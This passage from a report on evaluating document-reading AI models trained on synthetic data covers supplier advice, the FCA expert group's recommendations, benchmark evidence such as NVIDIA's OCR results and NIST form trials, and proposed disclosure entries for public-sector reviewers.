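### What suppliers tell their customers

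Large suppliers already tell customers to test for themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that customers assess any of its AI services on their own content for each use case. This advice appears in *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, its service card for software that reads identity documents, which also tells customers to consider whether people need to review the output.

Microsoft says it can't test every situation, and that it often tests financial documents but has less coverage of medical ones. In a separate note on text recognition, it warns that using the output directly to award or deny benefits can cause errors, and advises customers to combine the output with human oversight.

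In its bias statement for the document-reading model Nemotron-Parse 2.0, NVIDIA lists handwriting and low-resolution scans among the known risks and tells users to evaluate the model on their own representative documents. NVIDIA did not measure fairness between demographic groups, and it answered "Not Applicable" when asked which adversely affected groups it had tested for comparable outcomes. It describes the results on where the model performs worst as "pending".

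These statements are candid, and a supplier of general-purpose software can't know what every customer's forms look like. But if a benefits office assumes that its supplier has done the testing and skips its own bias review, it may end up with software that nobody has checked for bias on forms like its own.

### The FCA's expert group

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up a Synthetic Data Expert Group in 2023, with about 20 members from industry, universities and public bodies. Its final report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), supports much of this approach. The members write that testing typically needs data that closely matches the conditions in which the model will work. They warn that a model tested on synthetic data may appear to perform well and then fail on real inputs.

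The group suggests "stage gates" between design and testing and between testing and production, where a project must meet set standards before it can continue. It also recommends training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data, while checking whether the real data is itself biased or incomplete. It advises teams to investigate any unexplained improvement, because the training and test data may contain copies of the same records. It also suggests agreeing in advance how large a difference between synthetic and real results would mean that developers should return to the generator.

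Another of their checks, examining which features a model relies on, needs no extra test data. Members found that some models trained on synthetic data relied heavily on a few features. A lender could compare which application details most affect the decisions of a model trained on synthetic records and one trained on real records, and ask a specialist whether the difference makes sense.

The report's weakness is that it leaves the standards to each firm, so a bank could pass its own stage gate with 15 handwritten forms. The report is also not official guidance, and the FCA states that it implies no compliance with data-protection law. But the group is clearer about that law than the official who wrote "no personal data used". It advises firms to consider data protection both when they use personal data to generate synthetic records and when they build a model that will later process personal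 data.

### Evidence that these tests catch failures

NVIDIA's *Building a Fast Multilingual OCR Model with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares Nemotron OCR v2, which was trained on 12 million synthetic images and about 680,000 real ones, with other OCR programs on synthetic and real pages. Scores give the fraction of text a program got wrong. Nemotron did better than OpenOCR on synthetic Chinese pages (0.035 versus 0.061) but worse on real ones (0.072 versus 0.033).

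The test on real data reversed the ranking, as it did for the chemical-drawing models. NVIDIA had made the synthetic test pages with SynthDoG and its own model's training pages with a modified version of the same program, which probably favoured that model. A buyer might still prefer it because it is more than 20 times as fast, but a buyer who saw only the synthetic results would wrongly think it was also more accurate.

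Testing on real data isn't enough if the test leaves out part of the job. NIST held two public trials of form-reading software in the 1990s. In the first, the software read isolated handwritten characters, and more than half of the entrants misread fewer than 5 percent of the digits. In the second, it read whole answers about jobs and industries from real census forms, and got between 40 and 80 percent of the fields wrong. The best system could match the census staff only by rejecting more than 45 percent of the fields.

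Part of that jump comes from the length of the answers. They averaged about 13 characters, so an error rate of 5 percent per character would put an error in about half of them. More importantly, an organisation's result in the first trial did not predict its result in the second. The hardest step on the real forms was separating the letters, and in the first trial the software received letters that were already separated.

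Wilson and colleagues also say that this kind of mistake contributed to the failure of a document-processing system at the IRS, the US tax authority. Testing parts of a system separately means giving each part idealised input, which makes the results look too good. The failure had other causes too, and the input was idealised rather than synthetic in the modern sense, but a rendered form is idealised in much the same way.

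Organisations vary in how they follow these practices, but the evidence here is too limited to show what is typical. Wilson and colleagues write that many projects failed because somebody skipped a step in their procedure, but they give no count. Kapania's interviewees said that evaluation gets fewer resources than training. The Department for Work and Pensions checked its letter reader on real post every day, while Social Security Scotland had no formal benchmark for its form reader.

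### What a reviewer should require

An official reviewing a form reader needs to know what data the model was trained and tested on, but doesn't need to understand how it works. The UK Statistics Authority recommends that anyone sharing a synthetic data set state its intended use, how they made it, whether it is fully or partly synthetic, its fidelity and its limitations. The FCA's group would add who is responsible for the data and for the model that uses it. Both lists are useful, but they mainly describe the data set, and a reviewer also needs to know how the finished system performs on real inputs.

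Four entries would cover this. The table shows invented answers for a benefits office that has tested its software properly and found a problem.

| Entry | Example of a useful answer |
|---|---|
| Source of the training data | 100,000 rendered forms with invented claimants. The base model had learned from real scans, which its developer has not identified. |
| Source of the test data | 600 real forms received from March to May, half typed and half handwritten, chosen at random within each stratum. Two clerks transcribed each one. |
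| Score for each stratum | Typed: 0 of 300 forms had an error in a field that affects the claim, so the rate is below 1%. Handwritten: 41 of 300 did, so the rate is probably between 10% and 18%. |
| Real inputs never tested | Photographed forms, and forms with extra sheets attached. Only four writers said that they had a tremor, too few for a score. |

If the second entry contains only rendered forms, the third should read "not measured on real forms", regardless of the synthetic score, and the fourth should list every kind of form the office receives.
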